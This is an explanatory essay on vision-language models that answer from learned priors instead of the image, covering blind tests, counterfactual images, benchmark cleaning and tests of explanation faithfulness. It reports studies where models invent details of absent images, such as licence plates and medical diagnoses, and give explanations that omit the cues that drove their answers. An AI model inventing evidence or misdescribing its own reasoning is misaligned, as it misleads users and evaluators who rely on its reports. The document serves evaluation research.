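# Requiring vision-language models to ignore world knowledge and answer from visual features alone

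## What the rule asks for and which knowledge it can exclude

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Training on very large collections of text and pictures gives a VLM prior knowledge (the prior), meaning what it would answer without looking at the image. Visual evidence is what a viewer can see in the image. An image-only rule is any requirement that the model answer from the visual evidence and ignore the prior. In most pictures the prior and the visual evidence agree, so the rule matters only when they conflict.

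In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models of 2025 pictures of animals edited to have an extra leg and asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" The pictures showed 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. The models counted correctly on unedited pictures but were right on 2.12% of the edited ones. For a five-legged dog, the usual wrong answer was "four", the number of legs dogs normally have.

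The answer "four" could have come from the wording of the question, from recognising a dog, or from a stored fact about dogs. An instruction such as "use no world knowledge" does not specify which of these sources it forbids, and taken literally it forbids too much.

### How a picture becomes an answer

Most VLMs have three parts, a design that *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant recipe. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts each list into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If V is the image, E the encoder, P the projector and x the text so far, the model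 computes the probability p(y | P(E(V)), x) for each possible next token y. This probability depends on both the image and the text, and the function p is itself learned in training, so nothing in the formula restricts the answer to information from the image.

The patches that show the fifth leg therefore get no special treatment. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the Qwen 2.5 VL models as entering the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". In the largest Gemma 4 model, the language model has more than fifty times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the vision encoder, which has 550 million, and an image takes up at most 1,120 visual tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

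The imbalance in training data matters more than the imbalance in size. Language models learn from trillions of tokens of text, far more than the paired images and text later used to connect them to an encoder, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is why VLMs rely on the prior. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the training sequence for one widely used family of models. The developers began with a finished language model, trained only the projector on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all the parts together in three further stages of roughly 1 trillion, 1 trillion and 100 billion tokens. They included text without images in all three later stages, partly to protect the model's language ability.

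Developers also put world knowledge into these models on purpose. The Qwen Team built a large dataset around well-defined entities such as animals, landmarks, food and vehicles, sampled the prominent ones more heavily, and replaced sparse captions with longer ones that name the main entity and describe its appearance. Training data built this way will include many ordinary dogs and almost no five-legged ones. For developers this is a success, since most users want a model that recognises things.

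Developers could not avoid the prior by choosing training images more carefully, because some of it comes from earlier training on text. A model can learn from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 13 stripes. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text only, then connected them to a vision encoder using a comparatively small amount of image data. The choice of text affected how well the resulting VLMs handled visual tasks. Visual reasoning ability came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, while perception came from a broader mix of text and depended more on the encoder and the image data. Some newer models are trained on text and images together from the start (early fusion), but they use much the same text.

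Prior knowledge can enter an answer through the question, since the words "legs" and "animal" already make "four" a likely continuation. Less obviously, it may also enter through the visual tokens that the language model receives as the image. Encoders usually learn by matching pictures to captions, and a caption is more likely to mention a dog than to count its legs. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a single visual token can decode to cues for both the prior and what the picture shows, and masking the tokens that encode prior cues weakens the prior's influence on the answer.

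Stored knowledge can also influence the answer late in the model's processing. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, in five open models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. They traced answers from memory to 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the sequence. Most of these heads were in the second half of the network. Switching them off flipped 68–96% of the answers that had come from memory, but only 0.8–7.5% of those that had followed the image.

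In those colour tests, the models tended to answer from the image even when asked about world knowledge. Shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they gave the usual colour only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time. This is the opposite of the error with leg counts, so a general claim that VLMs favour memory over the image would be wrong about colour, at least for models of this size.

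The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, a current design, has no separate encoder. It passes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix into the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) compared how the model represents the same image alongside different texts and sounds, and found almost no difference until layer 12, where the similarity drops quickly. In the usual design, the encoder does not receive the question, so the question cannot change the encoder's output. Training has produced a similar separation in this model, with the early layers acting as an encoder.

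### Why the rule cannot exclude all knowledge

To count the dog's legs, a model has to distinguish legs from a tail, a shadow or a fence post. "Leg" is a category the model learned, as are "stripe" and "dog", and the pixels don't contain these labels. Without learned categories, a model could not identify any legs, including the fifth.

Some questions require knowledge beyond categories. Li and colleagues use pictures in which a pencil outweighs a basketball on a balance scale, and point out that the answer to "which is heavier" is "not written in the pixels". A viewer has to know that the lower pan holds the heavier object. A sensible image-only rule lets the model use that knowledge but not the knowledge that basketballs outweigh pencils. It excludes only knowledge that the model would use instead of the picture, not knowledge that helps it interpret the picture. Because this distinction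 depends on the question, the rule has to specify what is allowed for each kind of question.

Psychologists have long argued about the same line in people. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the visual system works out what is there from incomplete clues. Jerome Bruner revived the idea in the 1940s and 1950s. He denied that there is any "innocent eye" and held that people always see a thing as something, such as a chair or a face. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, recounts the experiments behind this view. In one, viewers needed a much longer exposure to recognise an anomalous playing card, such as a black ace of hearts, than a regular one. This is probably the closest human parallel to showing a model a five-legged dog.

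Pylyshyn concluded that an early stage of vision, which works out shapes and surfaces, has no access to what the viewer knows or expects. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. On his account, knowledge acts before that stage, by directing attention, and after it, when the viewer identifies the thing seen. To recognise a woman as Ms Jones, a viewer may draw on anything he knows about her, including her habits and whereabouts. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, replied that early vision is at best one component of perception, so knowledge could still influence perception even if it cannot influence early vision.

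Firestone (2019), in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, links the view that vision is sealed off from cognition to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 work as well as to Pylyshyn. He also quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who takes the opposite view that the lines between perception and cognition are "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of thought on sight, such as a heavy backpack making hills look steeper. They argued that none of this work gives compelling evidence that knowledge or desire changes what people see. They accept that vision makes unconscious inferences, but hold that these happen within the visual system itself, which is why the illusions persist even when people know the truth.

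An image-only rule does not depend on who is right in this debate. Even Pylyshyn, who argued that one stage of vision is sealed off from knowledge, placed recognition outside that stage, so a rule that lets a model say "dog" already allows some background knowledge. A person looking at the Müller-Lyer figure can report both that the lines look unequal and that they are equal, and can keep the two reports apart. An image-only rule similarly asks for a report on the display alone. The comparison is limited, because the illusion persists despite what the viewer knows, whereas in the dog example the answer "four" legs follows knowledge instead of the display.

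### Recognising a thing and recalling facts about it

The model gets from the picture to the answer "four" in two steps. It recognises a dog, then recalls that dogs have four legs. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two steps for factual questions about pictures. Given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, a VLM must first form a representation of that glacier and then retrieve "Argentina".

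A VLM can recognise the subject of a picture and still fail to recall what it has stored about it. To test recall separately from recognition, researchers had fourteen VLMs name the subject of each picture and discarded every picture that a model misnamed. They then compared each model's answers to factual questions about the remaining pictures with the answers it or its underlying language model gave when the question named the subject in words. Eleven of the fourteen recalled less from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30% to 19%, and GPT-4o from 77% to 73%. In the three weak models that the researchers examined internally, the subject's identity emerged only in the middle layers, after the early layers in which the language model normally retrieves facts about a named subject.

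Newer models fail more often at the first step, recognising the subject. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 1,257 questions about entities that only the picture identifies. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the subject, and the models corrected 84.9% of those once the question named it. This does not conflict with the results of Venhoff and colleagues, who had removed the misrecognised pictures, so their figures cannot measure how often recognition fails.

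Recognition and recall can fail separately, and a rule can forbid either one. If it forbids only recall, the model may still name the glacier. Forbidding recognition also removes the starting point for recall.

### Four rules of increasing strictness

The phrase "answer only from the image" can mean at least four different things. Each requirement in the table below includes the ones above it.

| Rule | What it excludes | An answer about the five-legged dog that keeps it |
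|---|---|---|
| Wording rule: do not answer from the question's wording | Answers that the text would produce without the picture | "Four, because this is a dog." |
| Typical-case rule: do not assume the typical case | A usual value in place of a visible one | "Five. It is a dog, so it can bark." |
| Stored-facts rule: do not infer facts from the subject's identity | Anything about the subject that the picture does not show | "Five. It is a dog. The picture does not show whether it can bark." |
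| Identity rule: do not use remembered identity at all | The name or kind of the subject, and all that follows from it | "Five. The animal has short brown fur and stands on grass." |

The wording rule is the weakest. The question "How many legs does this dog have?" can lead a system that has received no picture to answer "four", and a request to describe "the dog's four legs" is even more likely to. But a model that looks at the picture, recognises a dog and answers "four" still follows the rule. It would have said "two" if shown a chicken, so its answer does depend on the image, but on the kind of animal rather than the number of legs visible. A blind test, which asks the same questions with the images removed, can therefore show that the wording was enough to produce the answer, but not that the model counted.

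*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest precedent for a graded scale. It separates the influence of the prompt from the influence of training. One level of the benchmark pairs an atypical picture with a neutral question, and another pairs an ordinary picture with a prompt that asserts something false about it. On multiple-choice items, GPT-5.1 scored 77.48% with atypical pictures and 83.11% with misleading prompts. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.05% and 78.81%. The two levels use different pictures, so a gap of a few points within one model may reflect easier images. Image difficulty is less likely to explain why two models that answered the same items showed opposite patterns. The reversal suggests that doing well on the wording rule does not predict doing well on the typical-case rule.

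Under the typical-case rule, the only acceptable count is five, because the picture shows the number and the model may not replace it with the usual one. The rule still lets the model fill in what the picture hides. If an ordinary dog stands side-on with one leg hidden behind another, the model may answer "four", since nothing in the picture contradicts that. The rule is hard to apply in practice because what counts as "typical" varies from model to model. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked models their questions without images and found that agreement between models on the expected answer fell below 80%. A tester who uses the same "usual answer" for every model will therefore sometimes conclude that a model followed a prior it does not have.

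The stored-facts rule goes further and excludes facts that the picture does not show. The model may name the Perito Moreno Glacier but may not add that it is in Argentina, unless a sign or flag in the photograph indicates this. For the dog with a hidden leg, it may say only that three legs are visible. How much the rule limits an answer depends on the question. In the tests of *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), supplying the subject's name improved performance by about 39% on one class of questions, where recognising the subject was the main obstacle, but by only about 1% on another, which depended on fine visual attributes. The rule excludes little that a user needs to learn what something looks like, but nearly everything needed to learn where a building stands or who designed it.

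The identity rule excludes the name as well. Min and colleagues give the example of a painting of two bearded men in reddish robes, with two keys lying beside the one who is seated. Keys are the traditional attribute of Saint Peter. Under the stored-facts rule, a model may answer "Saint Peter" but must not describe his life. Under the identity rule, it may report the men, the robes and the keys.

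Whoever imposes the identity rule must specify how general a word has to be before it no longer counts as identity. "Rex" plainly identifies a dog, and "Great Dane" probably does. "Dog" is debatable, and "animal" must be allowed for the question to make sense. Rules against naming people need their own definitions because they usually exist to protect privacy.

The identity rule also cannot guarantee, however it is worded, that the identity played no part in the computation. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had ended in a wrong identification and inserted a distinctive visible detail, such as the keys, just before the model's first wrong guess. Correct identifications rose by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised them by 2.1 points. So the details most worth reporting are also the ones most likely to lead the model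 to the identity. A rule can still keep the name out of an answer, and a tester can check whether the answer changes when the subject is replaced with an unfamiliar one that has the same visible features.

### Why a vague rule cannot be checked

Vo and colleagues also altered the logos on sports shoes, giving an Adidas logo four stripes instead of three. When a model is asked how many white stripes the logo has, it can get the correct answer, four, from the picture. The researchers also asked, "Are the logos on these shoes Adidas logos?" They marked "No" as correct, but all five models answered "Yes".

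The models were not obviously wrong. Someone who sees such a shoe in a market might well call it a fake or misprinted Adidas logo, and "Adidas" is still the natural word in either case. The answer "No" is also a problem under an image-only rule, because a viewer can reach it only by remembering that the genuine logo has three stripes, not four. The question usefully tests whether a model notices a departure from the norm, but a model that obeyed the stored-facts rule perfectly could not answer it, and under the identity rule the question makes no sense. The researchers' parallel question for animals, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", avoids this problem because counting is enough to answer it. A score that pools the two questions mixes obedience to the picture with knowledge of trademarks.

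Small differences in wording can have the same effect. One of Li and colleagues' test prompts begins with "Consider only the image" and continues with a question about how many legs a horse has. Without that instruction, the question is about horses in general and "four" is correct, so the instruction has to make it about one edited horse. Lietzow and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what colour the strawberry is "here" in one condition and "usually" in the other. Ma and colleagues reject the question "what color is the watermelon?" because it could refer to the flesh or the rind. They also reject "what is unusual in this image?", which reveals that something is wrong before the model has processed the image.

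A checkable rule has to name the object and the property, and say how to handle anything the picture does not show. For counting an animal's legs, the rule might be "Report the number of legs visible on the animal in this picture, whatever kind of animal it is, and say so if a leg may be hidden." Two people grading by this rule will mark the same answers wrong, but they may not agree if the rule is only "use no world knowledge."

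### Who needs the rule

Evaluators need the rule to interpret their scores. On a benchmark of ordinary photographs, a model gets full marks if it recognises a dog and recites what dogs are like, so evaluators who want to measure sight have to enforce at least the typical-case rule. This is still necessary with newer models. Ma and colleagues tested three commercial models on pictures of rare but possible scenes, counting only the items that the model had answered wrongly without the image. When shown the image, GPT-5.5 repeated its wrong answer 26.01% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 28.64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30.44%.

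Transcribers perhaps have the clearest case for such a rule. In another example from Ma and colleagues, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what he wrote, most of the mainstream models they tried answered 114. Such silent corrections destroy information that a teacher marking homework or an archivist copying an old account book needs the transcript to preserve. These users want the typical-case rule, and a much stricter one would serve them badly because reading poor handwriting takes knowledge of letters and words.

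Inspectors look for departures from the norm, and a model that assumes the norm will miss them. To check whether a bracket has all its bolts, a model should count the bolts in the photograph and then compare the count with the specification. The count should follow the typical-case rule. The comparison needs outside knowledge, and supplying the specification in writing is safer than relying on the model's memory of similar brackets. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes industrial objects, common objects and medical images among its test domains.

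Clinicians are the hardest case because a scan means little without medical knowledge. A model under the identity rule could describe a pale region but could not call it a lung. A clinician can reasonably demand that the description of the scan follow the typical-case rule, so that the report includes a missing organ or an extra rib even though most patients have neither. Whether the diagnosis should then account for how common a disease is depends on a different question, which is when using prior knowledge is rational.

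## Testing whether the question can be answered without the picture

The blind test is a sensible first check on the wording rule because it needs no new pictures and no access to the model's internals. If a model scores as well without pictures as with them, its score is not evidence that it can interpret them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the benchmark normally and record the full score.
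2. Send the same prompts again without the images. Change nothing else, and do not mention that the images are missing.
3. Compare this blind score with the full score and with chance, the score that random guessing would give (25% on questions with four options).
4. Repeat the blind run several times and list the questions that the model keeps getting right.
5. Drop those questions, or rewrite them so that the text no longer gives the answer away.

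It can be easy to rewrite a question so that it requires the image. For example, "What is the capital of Nebraska?" can become "What is the capital of the highlighted area in the image?", as suggested in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the benchmark MMStar. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which describes a Polish benchmark, adds a companion test that keeps the image and removes the question. On multiple-choice items, the model then sees only the image and the options, so a high score suggests that patterns in the options give away the answer.

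Researchers have known for a decade that some visual questions can be answered without the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on the original VQA dataset. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they mostly asked about clock towers when there was one. To balance the dataset for its second version, workers looked at 24 similar photographs and picked one that gave the same question a different answer. A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 41.4% on the balanced one. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that was not yellow, so balancing with real photographs left some of the strongest priors in place. MMStar's developers instead discarded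 any candidate question that more than two of eight text-only models could answer, then chose 1,500 of the rest by hand.

### What models describe when there is no picture

A blind test usually records only whether the answer was right. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) also looked at what the models wrote. They assembled Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about pictures that do not exist, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and newspapers. They sent each question as plain text to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a "mirage".

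On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

When the researchers added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%, probably because the instruction implies that there is an image. Anyone who requires answers from the image alone should therefore also tell the model what to do if there is no image, and use software to check that one was attached.

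The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. Diseases outnumbered normal findings in its answers, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. Because the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, the experiment shows what the model invents when misled. It doesn't show how often the model would invent findings without that claim.

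Larger tests later in 2026 found the same behaviour. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples. In the text-only runs of *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which covered 28 models, only 9.2% of responses acknowledged that a necessary image was missing.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way developers train VLMs. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer A, given the question Q and the image V. The best possible model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

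I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If most answers are predictable from their questions, it is small, and training gives the model little reason to look. Training data also contain no examples with a missing image, so nothing teaches the model to decline. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it instead answers about the image that would most plausibly accompany the question. This would explain the excess of disease, since medical images tend to enter datasets because they show something.

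They also tested models on blank images and real images of the wrong subject. Before any extra training, the models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of these inputs. Training them to decline cut the rate to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Most of the remaining failures were on wrong images from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also led one model, trained four times, to refuse between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images.

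### How much of a score the images account for

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six public benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

The mirage score, which is a model's score without images divided by its score with them, exaggerates how much the text reveals because it includes lucky guesses. Random guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images would have a mirage score of about 71% even if it learned nothing from the text.

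Subtracting the points that random guessing would earn gives a fairer measure of how much a model's score depends on the images, since those points take no skill. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 university-level questions with four options each. Without the images, it answered 829 correctly, or 47.9%. Random guessing would earn 25.0 points of the full score, the text added 22.9, and the images added the remaining 28.1. The images therefore account for 37% of the whole score, or 55% of the score above chance.

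The same calculation is possible for two more models and two more benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy), which both have five options per question. The last column gives scores with images on the questions that remained after a cleaning procedure called B-Clean.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (chance 25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
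| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (chance 20%) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MicroVQA (chance 20%) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |

Asadi and colleagues state that the blind score exceeded the gain from adding images in every pairing of model and benchmark. Their results contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, whose gain from images exceeded its blind score on both MedXpertQA-MM (39.9 points) and MicroVQA (36.7 points). Their broader finding that the text of these benchmarks reveals a great deal about the answers still holds.

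On some benchmarks, models can rarely answer without the picture. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 new questions about images and videos that require everyday inference and a free-form answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the image or video and 6.6% without it. It answered only 4 of the 522 correctly in all three blind attempts, and most of its correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers. Free-form answers are harder to guess, and new questions are less likely to be in the training data. Across the 28 models in *Science Edge Evaluation*, by contrast, accuracy fell only from 35.5% to 21.0% when the images were removed.

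The wording of the blind prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than with the unchanged prompt. On MMMU-Pro, the unchanged prompt gave higher accuracy in 23 of the 30 subjects, and the request to guess did so in 5. The researchers think that a model uses hidden patterns when it behaves as if it has an image, but not when it is openly guessing. They did not test this by examining the model's internals, and the request to guess might simply make it more cautious. Either way, a tester who announces the missing image will underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy, which suggests that it had learned something about those datasets in training.

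### Removing the questions that text can answer

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for making an existing benchmark fairer to a chosen group of models. Each model first answers every question without images, and the tester deletes every question that at least one model got right. The tester can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training set, then delete any remaining questions that model can answer. Finally, all the models in the group answer the questions that are left, this time with images.

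Without the optional step, the procedure kept 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 and 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042. The ranking of the three models changed on two of the benchmarks. Both changes involved models that ended up within about two points of each other, which is too small a gap to rank them reliably with so few questions.

Much of B-Clean's deletion may be due to lucky guesses. If three models guess independently on a four-option question that cannot be answered without its picture, the chance that all three miss is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. B-Clean would therefore delete 58% of such questions. It deleted about 75% of MMMU-Pro. Real models make guesses similar to one another's, which lowers the expected loss, but a single blind run still cannot separate a lucky guess from a leaked answer, so the procedure above repeats the run.

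The deletion also makes the cleaned scores hard to interpret. Every model used in the cleaning got all the remaining questions wrong without the picture, so one that repeats its answers after seeing the picture will score zero. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, slightly below chance, is therefore not a direct measure of how well it uses images. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned scores only for comparing models that took part in the cleaning.

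A blind test can also remove too few questions, because it catches only those that a model can already answer without the picture. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark itself. They divided a test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth, rotating until every question had a score. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video, this training raised the blind score by 17.9 points. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions had the answer "2". In an ordinary blind test, scores were similar on MMStar (24.2%) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5%), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench part.

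Asadi and colleagues extended the same idea to ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of its public training questions, with the images removed. On the held-out test, the model beat every leading VLM they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore get a top score on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, though this result does not show that the VLMs themselves ignored the images.

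Brown and colleagues also compare each round of pruning with removing the same number of questions at random, a check that B-Clean lacks. On VSI-Bench, handwritten filters removed 54% of the questions and widened the gap between one trained model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, pruning did no better than random removal, and training on the test set had revealed few learnable patterns. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, seemingly mostly from general knowledge.

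### Whether the model ignored a picture it had

A model that can answer a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, for evidence of whether the image was used. They asked each question with and without its image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like".

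They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds of response apart while the image was present. In the main comparison, which used reworded versions of the same question, simple probes on the models' running internal state were right up to 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance was 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time, so the activations hold a little information beyond the wording.

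Probes trained on the difference between activations with and without the image did far better, reaching 97.4% in one test. That figure warrants caution because the labels depend partly on whether the model declined to answer without the image, and the difference includes activations from that same response. The labels are also uncertain because a model can use the image when it is present and still give the same answer without it.

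Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two forms. In the textual-bias form, the question makes the answer likely and the model uses no visual information. In the spurious-image form, the question gives too little information, so the model builds an internal representation of a plausible picture and answers from that. Rewording a benchmark's questions would help only with textual bias.

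To measure how much the wording gives away, they define a Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅).

Here a* is the correct answer, Q is the question, and Q∅ is an empty substitute, "What is the answer?". A positive value means that the question alone makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. If the logarithms are natural, 1.20 means that the question makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD the question makes the correct answer less likely on average, yet mirage-like responses were common and the probes worked best there.

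The researchers take this as a sign of spurious images, but they present the two forms as a hypothesis, which they did not test by intervening in the model. VQA-RAD also has many yes/no questions, on which two responses can easily agree by chance. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, the index is useful because it scores how far each question's wording leads to the answer.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) kept the picture but blurred the part the question is about, then measured how far the blur shifted the model's next-token probabilities. In six open models on three benchmarks, the shift was close to zero on 40% to 97% of samples. Blurring the whole image nearly always had an effect. In one check with Qwen3-VL-8B, the probabilities stayed almost unchanged on only 6.0% of samples under the full blur, compared with 41.5% under the local blur.

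The measurements are informative, but they do not show that models ignore the evidence on 40% to 97% of questions, because a blurred spoon may still be recognisable as a spoon, in which case the answer should stay the same. Zhang replies that a probe on each model's vision encoder could detect the blur 72% to 79% of the time. But a blur can be detectable without hiding what the object is, and chance for that probe was 50%. Many of the unaffected answers were also correct. On one benchmark that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the samples where the blur had the least effect. Zhang's method is best used to pick out confident answers for a closer look. A stronger version would replace the object with a different one, so that the correct answer changes.

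### Why an explanation is not evidence

A model's explanation of its answer is not reliable evidence that it used the picture. Models write sentences such as "I can see three white stripes" even without a picture, and Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real and absent images. Their text-only X-ray model also produced plausible visual explanations, though it could not see images.

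Explanations are unreliable with the picture present too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object from each picture in two datasets, 5,307 examples in all. For eight open VLMs, it measured how much the removal shifted the answer probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned the object. If explanations reported what mattered, the two would be strongly correlated. The average correlations were only 0.30 and 0.26 when the model explained its answer afterwards. They were lower, 0.20 and 0.13, when it reasoned step by step first, even though that reasoning looks more like a record of how the model reached its answer. In a control with one model, running the pictures through the same editing software without removing anything shifted the answer probabilities much less.

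*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation mentions a known influence on its answer. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of coloured polygons and added marks that endorsed a wrong answer. On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the endorsed answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases it did not mention the marks. In one scene it reported that a purple polygon was red. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the errors rose to 49, but the explanation failed to mention the hints in only 6 of them.

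The newer Qwen3.5-9B followed the hints less often. It followed the marks in 8 of 48 scenes when they appeared alone and in 24 when the written hint was added, and it mentioned a hint in all 24.

Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B for visual evidence before its answer cut its unexplained errors on 40 polygon scenes from 6 to none, but its total errors stayed at 39. Requiring a model to cite what it sees can therefore make its answers look more compliant without making them more accurate.

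Explanations are still useful as claims to check. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses another model to compare each descriptive sentence in a reasoning trace with the image, and reports the share that are false. This catches invented details, but a true description may not have influenced the answer. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests that influence directly by editing the visual details an explanation cites and asking the question again. If an explanation attributes a bird's identification to its red beak, but the answer and explanation stay the same when the beak is changed to yellow, the explanation was wrong about what influenced the answer.

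### Passing the test while following the prior

A low blind score shows that the text does not give away the right answer, but not that the model will answer from the picture rather than from its prior. The question about the five-legged dog passes the blind test, and B-Clean would keep it, because the likely blind answer, "four", is wrong. Yet the models that Vo and colleagues tested usually answered "four" even when given the picture. To find this failure, a tester has to use counterfactual images, in which the visible fact contradicts the usual one, and record which wrong answer the model gives.

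## Testing with pictures that contradict what the model knows

A counterfactual image can show whether a model followed prior knowledge or visual evidence, but only if the model has learned the usual fact and can detect the change in the image. A thorough test takes seven steps.

1. Choose a familiar subject with a feature that people can easily count or name, such as a dog's legs.
2. Show the model an ordinary picture of the subject and ask what it is and how many legs it has. Drop any subject that the model gets wrong.
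3. Change that one feature and keep the rest of the picture the same.
4. Have several people answer the question from the altered picture, and discard the picture if they disagree.
5. Ask the model a neutral question that leaves out the subject's name and the usual number, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"
6. Sort each answer as correct, prior-matching or other. For the five-legged dog, these are "five", "four" and any other number.
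7. Ask the same question about a control image, which shows the same number of parts without the familiar subject, to check that the model can count that many.

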